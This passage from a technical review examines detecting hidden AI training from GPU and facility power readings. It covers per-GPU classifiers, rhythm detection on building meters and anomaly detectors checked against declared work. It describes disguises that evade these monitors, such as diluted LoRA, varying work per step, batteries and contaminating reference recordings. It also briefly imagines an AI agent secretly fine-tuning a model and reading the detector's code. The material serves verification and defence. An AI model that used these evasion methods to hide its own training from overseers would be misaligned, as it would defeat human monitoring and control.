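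Some disguises also raised power use outside the GPU. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug comparison, everything in the desktop computer except the GPU drew 68–80 watts with ordinary AI and scientific workloads. Four families of disguise kept the main processor so busy that this figure rose to 180–230 watts. A server meter would record the extra power, but NVML does not.

### A faster probe on the supply cable

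Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply wires of one H200 and took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They ran 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, using each for inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. They added 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU. They recorded each workload ten times, for a total of 930 ordinary recordings.

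A two-stage random forest sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The probe detects only changes in current and cannot measure average power, so the forest used only the pattern of those changes. Nearly all the signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the recordings to about 38,000 samples a second. A cheaper probe might therefore be good enough, at least for detecting undisguised training.

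The inference recordings contain only prefill and no text generation (decode). This makes the test harder in one respect, because prefill resembles the forward pass of training. But the result doesn't show how well the detector would classify decode, which takes up much of the time on a server that answers users.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings. For four of the models, they also measured how much the disguises slowed training.

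| Disguise | Caught by a detector trained only on ordinary recordings | Caught by a detector also trained on the other three disguises | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The ranges in the two detection columns are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models. The 48–88% for diluted LoRA is therefore a different kind of range from Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87%, whose endpoints are the detection rates for two separate families of disguise.

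Diluted LoRA often escaped because its optimiser update took up only about 1% of the recording, while the forest's features describe the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single update. They measured how strongly the current fluctuated and defined the depth of a dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median of the whole recording)

Steady work gives a depth near 0. Diluted LoRA typically gave about 0.68, so the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. An idle or throttled GPU can also produce a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal in the dip to lie below 10 kilohertz. If a recording passes both tests, the rule changes its label from inference to training. This raised the detection rate for diluted LoRA from 48–88% to 98–100%.

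The improved detection comes with more false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule raised no extra false alarms on the recordings used to choose it. On ordinary recordings held back from that choice, the false-alarm rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so a GPU doing only permitted work could set off about 430 extra false alarms a day if its work resembled these recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp also designed the rule after seeing how diluted LoRA evaded detection, so the 98% does not measure how well the rule would catch a disguise designed to defeat it.

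### What the disguises cost

The four disguises reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%, so a job would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Diluted LoRA, the only disguise that often worked, reduced throughput by 34% on the 21-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model and by 62–69% on the other three, compared with full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA is usually faster than full fine-tuning, so the loss compared with undisguised LoRA would be larger. LoRA also limits how much of the model the training can change.

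A threefold slowdown would be a serious deterrent to a large training run. An operator that needed 10,000 GPUs for three months would instead need about 33,000 GPUs for the same period, or the same GPUs for ten months. Rahman and Tajdari consider such slowdowns unviable at frontier scale, though they did not measure how much throughput fell in their hardest round. One of their disguises left the GPU idle for up to 95% of the time, which would make training take up to 20 times as long.

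The slowdown matters less to someone with a small job. A one-hour fine-tuning run would take a little over three hours at the largest slowdown that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

### Whether energy use gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that there is a fundamental limit to how well training can be disguised as inference, because training uses three times as much energy. An evader can shift the energy use or train less, but cannot remove the difference without giving up the weight updates. For LoRA, the ratio is closer to two than three.

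This helps a monitor only if the monitor knows how many tokens the GPU processed and whether it was reading or generating them. The threefold ratio compares training with reading a prompt, and generating text can use far more energy per token. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured the energy used for reading and generating on an A100 that handled one request at a time. With a prompt of 112,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.009 joules per prompt token and nearly 7 joules, roughly 750 times as much, per generated token. If a training token uses three times as much energy as a prompt token, each generated token would use as much energy as about 250 training tokens.

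The gap was even larger with short prompts, at around 850 times, but that figure is less reliable. Ruf and Detyniecki polled the GPU's power reading every millisecond, but an A100 updates that reading only about ten times a second, and the GPU can process a short prompt between updates.

Serving many requests at once brings the cost of generation down, because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that batch size alone can change energy per token by a factor of three to five. They measured a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3 32B, on one B200:

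| Task | Answers generated at once | Energy per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 512 | 0.151 J |
| Conversation | 128 | 0.209 J |
| Problem solving with long written reasoning | 128 | 0.312 J |

Training a model of this size takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a B200 draws 1,000 watts while doing 900 trillion operations a second, each token takes about 0.21 joules, which is in the middle of the range for inference. On these assumptions, a GPU could switch from answering users to training without using more energy per token.

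An operator could hide some training even if a monitor knew exactly how many tokens a GPU had generated. Suppose the operator declares that a B200 generated 3.2 million tokens of long reasoning, which would take about 1 million joules. If the GPU instead generated 3.2 million tokens of conversation in large batches, it would need only about half that energy. The remaining energy would be enough to train on roughly 2.4 million tokens. A monitor would therefore also have to check the batch size and the length of the answers.

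Running time is not enough to tell training from inference either. Karfakis and colleagues measured A100 runs whose durations differed by less than 10% but whose energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6. Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation because of the same uncertainty about energy per operation.

Neither classifier depended much on this argument. The second stage of Rahman and Tajdari's forest leaves out average power, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot measure it. Both detected training by its rhythm. Energy does not make training impossible to hide, because an evader can stretch or interrupt that rhythm, although this slows the training.

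The energy argument is more useful to a developer monitoring its own servers, because the developer can log each GPU's tokens, batch sizes and answer lengths and compare its energy use with past use under similar traffic. If the energy per token rises while the traffic stays the same, hidden training is one possible explanation.

### Comparing the two detectors

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
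|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | Nine NVML counters | Current probe on one supply cable |
| Readings per second | About 1 | 10 million |
| Window length | 30 seconds in the main result | 5 seconds |
| What the monitor has to trust | The server's software or tamper-resistant counters | The probe and its seals |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in a server | One H200 |
| Disguises | 20 families, two of them designed with knowledge of the detector | Four |

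Rahman and Tajdari's study covers far more hardware and disguises, so it is the better guide to what a detector can do when the monitor can trust the counters. An evader could falsify the counters, so Rahman has since started a project to add hardware sensors. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes the project.

The probe avoids this problem, but an inspector has to install it and keep it sealed. All the recordings came from one card, so we don't know whether the detector would work on another H200, let alone on a different GPU model.

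Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes evasion substantially harder. There is good physical reason to expect this, because an update that lasts a few dozen milliseconds can fall entirely between two NVML readings, but the probe takes hundreds of thousands of samples in that time. The detection rates do not prove it, though, since Rahman and Tajdari designed their hardest disguises with knowledge of the detector, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp used general ways of making training look like inference.

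Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on new recordings from an H200. He ran training and inference as separate processes on the same GPU, aiming for training to take 25%, 50% or 75% of the GPU's time. The detector trained only on ordinary recordings wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill windows but missed every window of the 50% run. The detector also trained on disguises detected all three runs but labelled every window of permitted prefill as training.

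Differences between the experiments may explain some of this failure. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and his equipment took about 200,000 samples a second instead of 10 million. But a working monitor would have to handle unfamiliar models and equipment. Kimpson also trained a similar classifier on recordings from the GPU he was monitoring. It correctly flagged every window of the three mixed runs, although its examples did not include that way of hiding training, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of text-generation windows. A detector therefore seems to need examples of the permitted work on the machines it will monitor. A developer can easily record these, but an inspector would need the operator's cooperation.

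### Small jobs and AI agents

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested a small covert job beside heavy traffic from real users. Their tests of diluted training come closest, but they wrote both the training and the inference, and the inference was a decoy. Rahman and Tajdari say that inference for many users at once is a gap in their data. Kimpson's smallest target share for training was 25%. A job that took 2% of a GPU's time would run for 0.6 seconds in a 30-second window, which is less than the interval between two NVML readings.

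Neither study used an AI agent as the evader. An agent secretly fine-tuning a model would probably start with one or a few GPUs and might well choose LoRA because it needs less memory. Rahman and Tajdari consider single-GPU training much less important than training across many GPUs, which is reasonable for a treaty on frontier models. But single-GPU training may be the main case for a developer worried about its own agents, and both detectors did worst on it. An agent that could read the detector's code would have the same advantage as the evader in Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round.

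The developer could run the missing experiment itself by asking an agent to hide a fine-tuning job on a server with real traffic, then checking whether a detector trained on data from that server flags the job.

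## Finding a training run from a facility's power meter

A detector for individual GPUs needs a reading from each one. A single meter on the building's power supply may be enough to detect a large training run, because thousands of GPUs speed up and slow down together, causing swings in their combined power draw. The research on this method assumes that the operator is trying to hide training from an outside inspector who owns the meter.

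### Why training makes a building's power rise and fall

In synchronised training, all GPUs must finish the current step and exchange gradients before any can start the next, so the whole cluster pauses at the same moment. An H100 draws close to its rated 700 watts while it computes and much less while it waits.

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, estimate the size of the swing as

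swing = number of GPUs × (full power − idle power) / efficiency of the power supply

With 100,000 H100s, an idle power of about 100 watts per GPU and an efficiency of 90%, the swing is 66.7 megawatts. Real swings are smaller because a GPU exchanging data draws more power than an idle one. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

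Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports power fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" when all the GPUs wait for an exchange or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to finish, or when the job starts or stops. The formula above gives a maximum swing of about 11 megawatts for 16,384 GPUs, so the phrase is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

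Servers that answer users work independently, so random variations in their power use partly cancel. If 10,000 servers each varied independently by 1 kilowatt, their total would vary by about 100 kilowatts (1 kilowatt × √10,000), compared with 10 megawatts if they varied in step. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also states that inference does not produce the repeated, facility-wide power swings of training.

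### How fast the rhythm is

Research on detection usually assumes that training steps repeat about once a second. The assumption comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), who modelled training as a cycle repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They chose this range because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz (one cycle per second).

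Measured jobs vary much more. Staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded a large job on H100 racks for *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They report that the interval between power drops ranges from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) reports steps of 10.1 to 16.1 seconds for three logged jobs.

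The Llama 3.1 run also completed less than one step a second. Each step processed 16 million tokens, which takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations at six operations per parameter per token. With 16,384 GPUs each doing 400 trillion operations a second, a step lasted about six seconds.

### Following a line that wanders

A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a recording occurs at each frequency, and a steady rhythm appears in it as a narrow line. But the rhythm of a real training run drifts, so a test for a line at one fixed frequency can miss it. One overheated GPU or congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours, and midday heat made the speed of the Llama 3.1 run vary by 1–2% over the day.

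In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues follow the line with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It processes a five-minute recording as follows:

1. Cut the recording into 16-second frames that overlap by half, which gives 36 frames.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the search band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.
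3. Compare each bin with the median bin of the same frame, so that a general rise in power does not look like a line.
4. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that stays on the strongest bins without jumping around.

The detector's score is the average strength of the best path:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

- N is the number of frames, and j numbers them.
- kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j.
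- L(kⱼ, j) is the natural logarithm of that bin's power divided by the frame's median. It is 0 for a typical bin and about 2 for a bin seven times as strong.
- |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of bins the path moves between frames, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each bin.
- "max" means that the detector takes the path with the highest total.

Without the penalty, the path would pick the strongest bin in every frame and score high on noise alone. With it, the path moves one bin only if doing so adds more than 1 in strength over the following frames.

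There are 23³⁶, or about 10⁴⁹, possible paths, but dynamic programming finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each bin in a frame, the program keeps only the best path that ends there. It then extends these 23 paths to every bin in the next frame and again keeps the best one for each bin, which takes 529 comparisons per frame.

The threshold was about 0.91. An example recording of inference scored 0.73, because even the best path through it linked only random fluctuations.

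### Results against an operator who is not hiding

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a facility. A main job took 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference. They simulated 200 five-minute recordings of each and allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%.

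The detector found every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. With an extreme drift of 1.5 Hz, it found 96%. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

The 1% false-alarm rate is based on 2 false alarms in 200 simulated recordings, so the true rate for the simulated facility could be around 3% from sampling error alone. The larger uncertainty is how well the simulation matches a real facility.

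### The meter it needs

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each may average over no more than half a second.

At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm correctly. Two readings a second correctly record only rhythms up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms appear at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still find them. Many meters filter out these false frequencies, so a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

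Averaging weakens the line because each reading mixes high and low power. A rhythm with frequency f, averaged over τ seconds, keeps this fraction of its size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When power swings once per second (1 Hz), averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it because each reading covers exactly one cycle. In the simulation, the detection rate was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging. An H100's default power reading averages over a full second, so it would be a poor source for this detector.

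Ordinary facility monitoring can be far too slow to show power use rising and falling every few seconds. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, sampled an eight-GPU server once a minute, which was enough to measure its energy use but not to show this pattern.

Electrical equipment between the GPUs and the meter can also suppress particular frequencies. When it removed 90–100% of the power swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to 45–63%.

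### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight kinds of disguise, assuming that the operator knew the detector and its threshold. The detector caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of the 46 settings. They later added a second version of the most effective disguise, which varies the amount of work in each step.

| Disguise | Largest share of five-minute windows hidden | Cost at that setting |
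|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between steps | 24% | 159% more time per token |
| Varying the work per step, first version | 55% | No lost speed, but 267% more compute for the same loss |
| Varying the work per step, second version | 73% | No lost speed expected, but 93% more compute for the same loss |
| Six other kinds | 0–3% | Measured for only two of them |

"Loss" here is the model's prediction error. Varying the work per step raises the compute needed because large steps use data inefficiently. A training step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and a larger batch gives a more accurate average, with diminishing returns. In the standard approximation, a step on a batch of size B makes

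B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow, where B_noise measures how much the gradient varies between examples. In the experiment, B_noise was about 14 units of work and an ordinary step used 8, so such a step made 36% of the possible progress. A step of 64 units would make 82%, which is 2.3 times the progress for eight times the work.

A three-month run that needed 93% more compute would take nearly six months on the same chips. Tuning the optimiser for the disguise reduced the extra compute only to 81%. But Kimpson and colleagues measured these figures on a model with 30 million parameters, and the approximation gives a smaller increase when B_noise is large compared with the ordinary batch. Its estimates for the first version range from 53% to 184%. At the measured B_noise it gives 163%, well below the 267% they observed, so it is not a reliable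 guide to the extra compute needed at frontier scale either.

### Adding up evidence over a day

A training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can combine many five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues keep a running total of the evidence rather than relying on the first alarm from a single window, because permitted work would set off about three such alarms a day.

They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work:

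p = (1 + number of permitted windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means permitted work rarely scores so high. The method converts each window's p into a multiplier, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplies the values of e from all the windows so far. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window with a mid-ranking score (p = 0.5) multiplies the product by 0.71, and a window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 permitted windows multiplies the product by 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

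On permitted work, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so e averages exactly 1. The product starts at 1 and, like a gambler's money in a fair game, doesn't grow or shrink on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however many windows there are. The inspector can therefore check the product after every window and raise an alarm at 1,000 without pushing the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

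In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the limit of 0.1%. The table shows how quickly the test caught 200 disguised runs of each version.

| Disguise | Caught within an hour | Within six hours | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the work per step, first version | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Varying the work per step, second version | 44% | 75% | 87% |

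Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. For nearly all of those runs, the product does not grow on average, so the test would probably never flag them. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its basic rhythm, which the simulation set at random. An operator who chose the rhythm deliberately would probably escape more than 13% of the time.

The guarantee also requires the windows of permitted work to be independent, but the same job may run for weeks. Suppose a permitted job has a faint rhythm that gives every window p = 0.1. No single window would be significant at the 1% level, but each would multiply the product by 1.58 and together they would set off a false alarm after 16 windows, or 80 minutes. An inspector would therefore have to calibrate the test on long recordings of the facility's own permitted work.

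### Loads that look like training

The detector finds a persistent rhythm, and other loads can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model and gave them to three more elaborate classifiers, which used several features of the power trace. All three had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings:

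- a full training step whose result the program discards
- the calculation of gradients without an update
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- a hardware controller that switches power up and down
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

A power meter cannot distinguish imitated training from real training, even in principle, because the hardware does the same work in both. This matters little, since an operator hiding a training run gains nothing by imitating one. Power-management controllers and regular bursts of other work are more troublesome because they could put an honest operator under suspicion. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz in a single A100, caused by the card's power management. In a large building, such rhythms should partly cancel because the cards' controllers are not synchronised. Servers that only process prompts,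 or that work through a large batch of test questions, may also repeat the same operations at regular intervals.

Gravitational-wave astronomers catalogue the frequencies at which their own instruments produce noise, and an inspector could do the same for a facility. But the inspector would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew the list could shift a training run's power fluctuations to a listed frequency.

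Some periodic power signals from ordinary equipment are easier to rule out. *Detection of dark compute* modelled six everyday loads, including a laser printer's heater, which cycles at 1.4 Hz. The heater's spectral lines appeared and disappeared with the print jobs, while the training job's lines stayed fixed for the whole hour.

A building's meter would be a poor way to find a small job started by an AI agent. The power draw of eight H100s training together swings by about 5 kilowatts at most, in a building that may draw tens of megawatts. The developer would have to run the detector on rack or server meters instead, and permitted training would still trigger it.

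### Gaps in the evidence

Ko and Zhu based their simulated training on published measurements, but they could not test their model against a real facility because facilities' power recordings are proprietary. In their model, power falls by 30% between the two phases of a training step. Jensen and colleagues show an H100 rack's power falling by 80%, which would make the line stronger than in the simulation.

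The simulated inference has weaker support. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model based on how serving software schedules requests. They did not check it against recordings, and the false-alarm rates depend on it. Public data may not provide the missing recordings soon. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of GPU power recordings, covers fine-tuning and inference but leaves multi-server training and whole-facility measurements for future work.

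Slow steps are a more immediate problem. The search band starts at 0.3 Hz, or one step every 3.3 seconds, so it misses the basic frequency of the Llama 3.1 run, about 0.17 Hz. The detector might still find such a run, because sharp power swings also produce lines at multiples of their basic frequency, such as 0.34 Hz and 0.51 Hz here, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. An inspector could extend the band downwards, but would need longer frames to separate the lower frequencies.

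Training can also avoid a shared rhythm if it is asynchronous, meaning that the GPUs do not wait for one another at every step. Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate or slower to train. To approximate asynchronous training, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run whose rhythm drifts and slips. Their three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings.

A related method, DiLoCo, lets groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would spread its training this way, perhaps over sites with about 5,000 chips each. Each site's power draw might still have its own rhythm, but according to *Detection of dark compute*, nobody has published a power measurement of a DiLoCo-style run.

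### Power smoothing

Even operators with nothing to hide have a good reason to remove the rhythm, because it can damage the power grid. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which a small, regular push builds up into a large oscillation. In 2019 a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 Hz, which reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. Choukse and colleagues describe limits that utilities set on power variation, for example between 0.1 and 20 Hz, a range that includes the detector's entire search band.

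| Method | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Software gives the GPU extra calculations whenever its activity drops | Wasted energy; training up to 5% slower in Microsoft's version |
| Power floor | The GPU keeps its own power above a set level | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power |
| Rack batteries | A battery charges during the pauses and discharges during the computation | Extra equipment and battery wear |
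| Site batteries | A large battery smooths the supply where the building meets the grid | High price; the wiring inside the building still carries the swings |

NVIDIA already builds adjustable minimum power levels and limits on how fast power can change into its GB200 systems. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes smoothing software that reads GPU activity every few milliseconds. EasyRider, a prototype 10-kilowatt rack battery from Jensen and colleagues, spreads a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more.

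Filler work and power floors probably don't hide a training run completely. On the GB200, the highest floor is 90% of rated power and short peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rating. For 100,000 GPUs rated at 700 watts, that is a variation of 14 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator that raised power use during pauses towards the level used during computation, and the detector still caught every run.

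Batteries are a greater threat to the method, because powerful enough ones could make the load look flat without storing much energy. If 100,000 H100s pause once a second for a fifth of a second, and their power draw falls by 66.7 megawatts each time, the batteries have to absorb about 11 megajoules, or 3 kilowatt-hours, per pause. The expense comes from equipment that can handle tens of megawatts and from the wear of more than 80,000 charging cycles a day.

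An inspector could not treat a battery as evidence of cheating, since the grid operator may have required it. A meter between the battery and the GPUs would still detect the training. So would a meter on the battery itself, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Choukse and colleagues recommend placing the batteries inside the racks, which would force the inspector to meter inside the racks too. With 72 GPUs per rack, a site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,400 racks. The inspector could find a run that uses most of the site by metering a few dozen racks chosen at random, because the sample would almost certainly include some of the run's racks, which all follow the same rhythm. A sample that size would usually miss a run confined to 10 racks.

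## Checking a machine against the work its operator declared

A monitor can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, whereas the methods for single GPUs and whole buildings all look for signs of training. This approach needs no examples of forbidden work and is harder to evade, because training has to resemble a permitted job. The main experiment on it assumes that an operator is hiding training from an outside inspector.

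### Trained classifiers and recorded signatures

Scher and Thiergart describe both approaches. In the one they call the default, an inspecting country runs many kinds of work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the labelled recordings and applies it to another country's data centre. The detectors built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp are of this type. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a classifier would work reliably between states, because the other country may use different software, model designs or even chips, and can run any code it likes to mislead the classifier.

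Alternatively, inspectors could get temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs, such as inference with a particular model on 128 H100s, while the inspectors confirm what is running and record measurements such as power draw and network activity. After that, they need only the measurements, unless the readings differ from the recordings or the operator introduces a new kind of job. Scher and Thiergart expect the measurements to depend little on the content of the prompts, so the operator could use harmless prompts during the recordings and keep sensitive ones private.

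Even temporary access to code could leak secrets, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. They left several practical questions open, including how finely to divide work into types and how stable the recordings would be over time. Kimpson tested the idea on a GPU's supply current in November 2026 and found no earlier test that used measurements from outside the chip.

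### How an isolation forest scores a recording

Kimpson's detector is an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes isolation forests as a common baseline for supercomputer monitoring, where labelled examples of faults are often missing. To build a tree, the program picks a random feature, such as how strongly the current fluctuates, and splits the recorded windows at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the groups this way until each window is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.

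To score a new window, the program follows it down every tree and counts the splits. An unusual window tends to separate from the rest after only a few. The formula, as Kadel, Li and Chen (2026) give it in *INSIGHT-HPC*, is

s = 2^(−h/c), where c = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

- h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window.
- n is the number of windows used to build each tree.
- H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1).
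- c is the number of splits that would be typical for a tree of this size.

With 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 6.9 scores 0.63. The monitor chooses a threshold and flags every window that scores above it.

### Kimpson's test on one GPU

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours. The permitted work was generating text (decode), reading prompts (prefill) and sitting idle. He fitted the forest to 57 minutes of this work, cut into five-second windows, using 25 features that describe the pattern of the current but not its level. He set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of windows exceeded in recordings of decode and idle from a different day.

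The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had never processed an example of training before. These windows included training disguised in five ways, such as by irregular timing, a lower power limit, or sharing the GPU with permitted inference.

Kimpson then ran the detector continuously over a separate day of recordings, in which 188 episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, interrupted text generation. Windows started one second apart, and the detector raised an alarm when it flagged three windows in any five. It caught all 188 episodes, but in 47 of them the alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

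The detector raised only one false alarm in the 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and the work included no prompt reading. The detector raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of text generation, but with so little data the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. A classifier that Kimpson had trained on examples of training raised three false alarms in the same 28 minutes.

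The gap between permitted and hidden work was narrow. The disguised run that most resembled permitted work scored as low as 0.658, not far above the threshold. The threshold was uncertain because it came from one short run each of decode and idle, and resampling those runs moved it between 0.545 and 0.641. An operator who designed a disguise against this detector might close the gap, but Kimpson did not test that. He also did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

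An alarm from this detector means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Non-AI programs scored as high as hidden training, and so did a training run that discarded all its updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### How the reference recordings can fail

The detector depends on two sets of reference recordings, one for fitting the forest and one for setting the threshold. Kimpson removed some of the permitted work from these sets to test the effect.

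| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | No false alarms |

When neither set included idle time, the detector treated an idle GPU as suspicious and stayed in alarm almost all the time. This made it useless, but an inspector would notice within minutes and could record the missing work.

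The error in the last row is much more dangerous. The forest had no examples of idle windows, so it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold. The threshold was then above the scores of hidden training too, so the detector missed it. An inspector would have had no reason to doubt the detector, because it raised no false alarms.

An operator could deliberately cause the same kind of failure by running training while the inspector makes the recordings. The forest may then treat training as normal, or the threshold may rise above the scores that training receives. In both cases, the detector later misses hidden training without raising extra alarms on permitted work. Kimpson found that even a small amount of training in the recordings can cause this.

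Contamination can also happen by accident. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, recorded an L40S GPU on a university cluster. Some of their early recordings of an "idle" GPU showed it 99% busy because other users' jobs were sharing it. They fixed this by reserving the GPU for one process at a time. A light background job would have been harder to notice.

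### Running known training as a control

An inspector can run known training on the monitored GPU to check whether the detector has silently failed. Kimpson's working detector flagged 100% of windows from undisguised training. The version that missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

A detector that can no longer detect disguised training may still flag undisguised training, because undisguised training is very different from permitted work. In one of Kimpson's contamination tests, the detector flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. In another, it missed all of a full fine-tuning run but still flagged all LoRA training. A control that used only LoRA would have made this detector appear to work.

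The controls therefore have to include several kinds of training, some of it mixed with permitted work. Even then, they test only the disguises the inspector has thought of, which is also the main weakness of trained classifiers. It is safer to prevent contamination by confirming what the GPU is running during the recordings. Kimpson notes a similar problem in verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare each warhead with a reference item and must first establish that the reference is genuine.

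### False alarms in related systems

Other researchers have used similar methods to find faults and attacks. In these studies, the machine's owner controls the measurements and nobody tries to corrupt the reference.

*ShadowScope*, which compares GPU programs with trusted recordings, reports a detection rate of 95–100% and an average false-alarm rate that ranged from 2% to 9% by type of attack. The highest false-alarm rate for a single program was 25%. That program's steps finished so quickly that the GPU's counters supplied fewer than 20 readings for each. Running other programs on the GPU at the same time made the readings less similar to the trusted recordings, which could raise the false-alarm rate.

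A cloud provider usually doesn't know what its customers are running, so it has no trusted recordings to compare with. In *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead compare each three-second window of telemetry with the rest of the same job. They combine an isolation forest with two other statistical tests and look up the flagged windows in a library of known faults. On healthy machines, none of the flagged windows matched a known fault when two of the three tests had to agree, compared with 3.3% when one test was enough.

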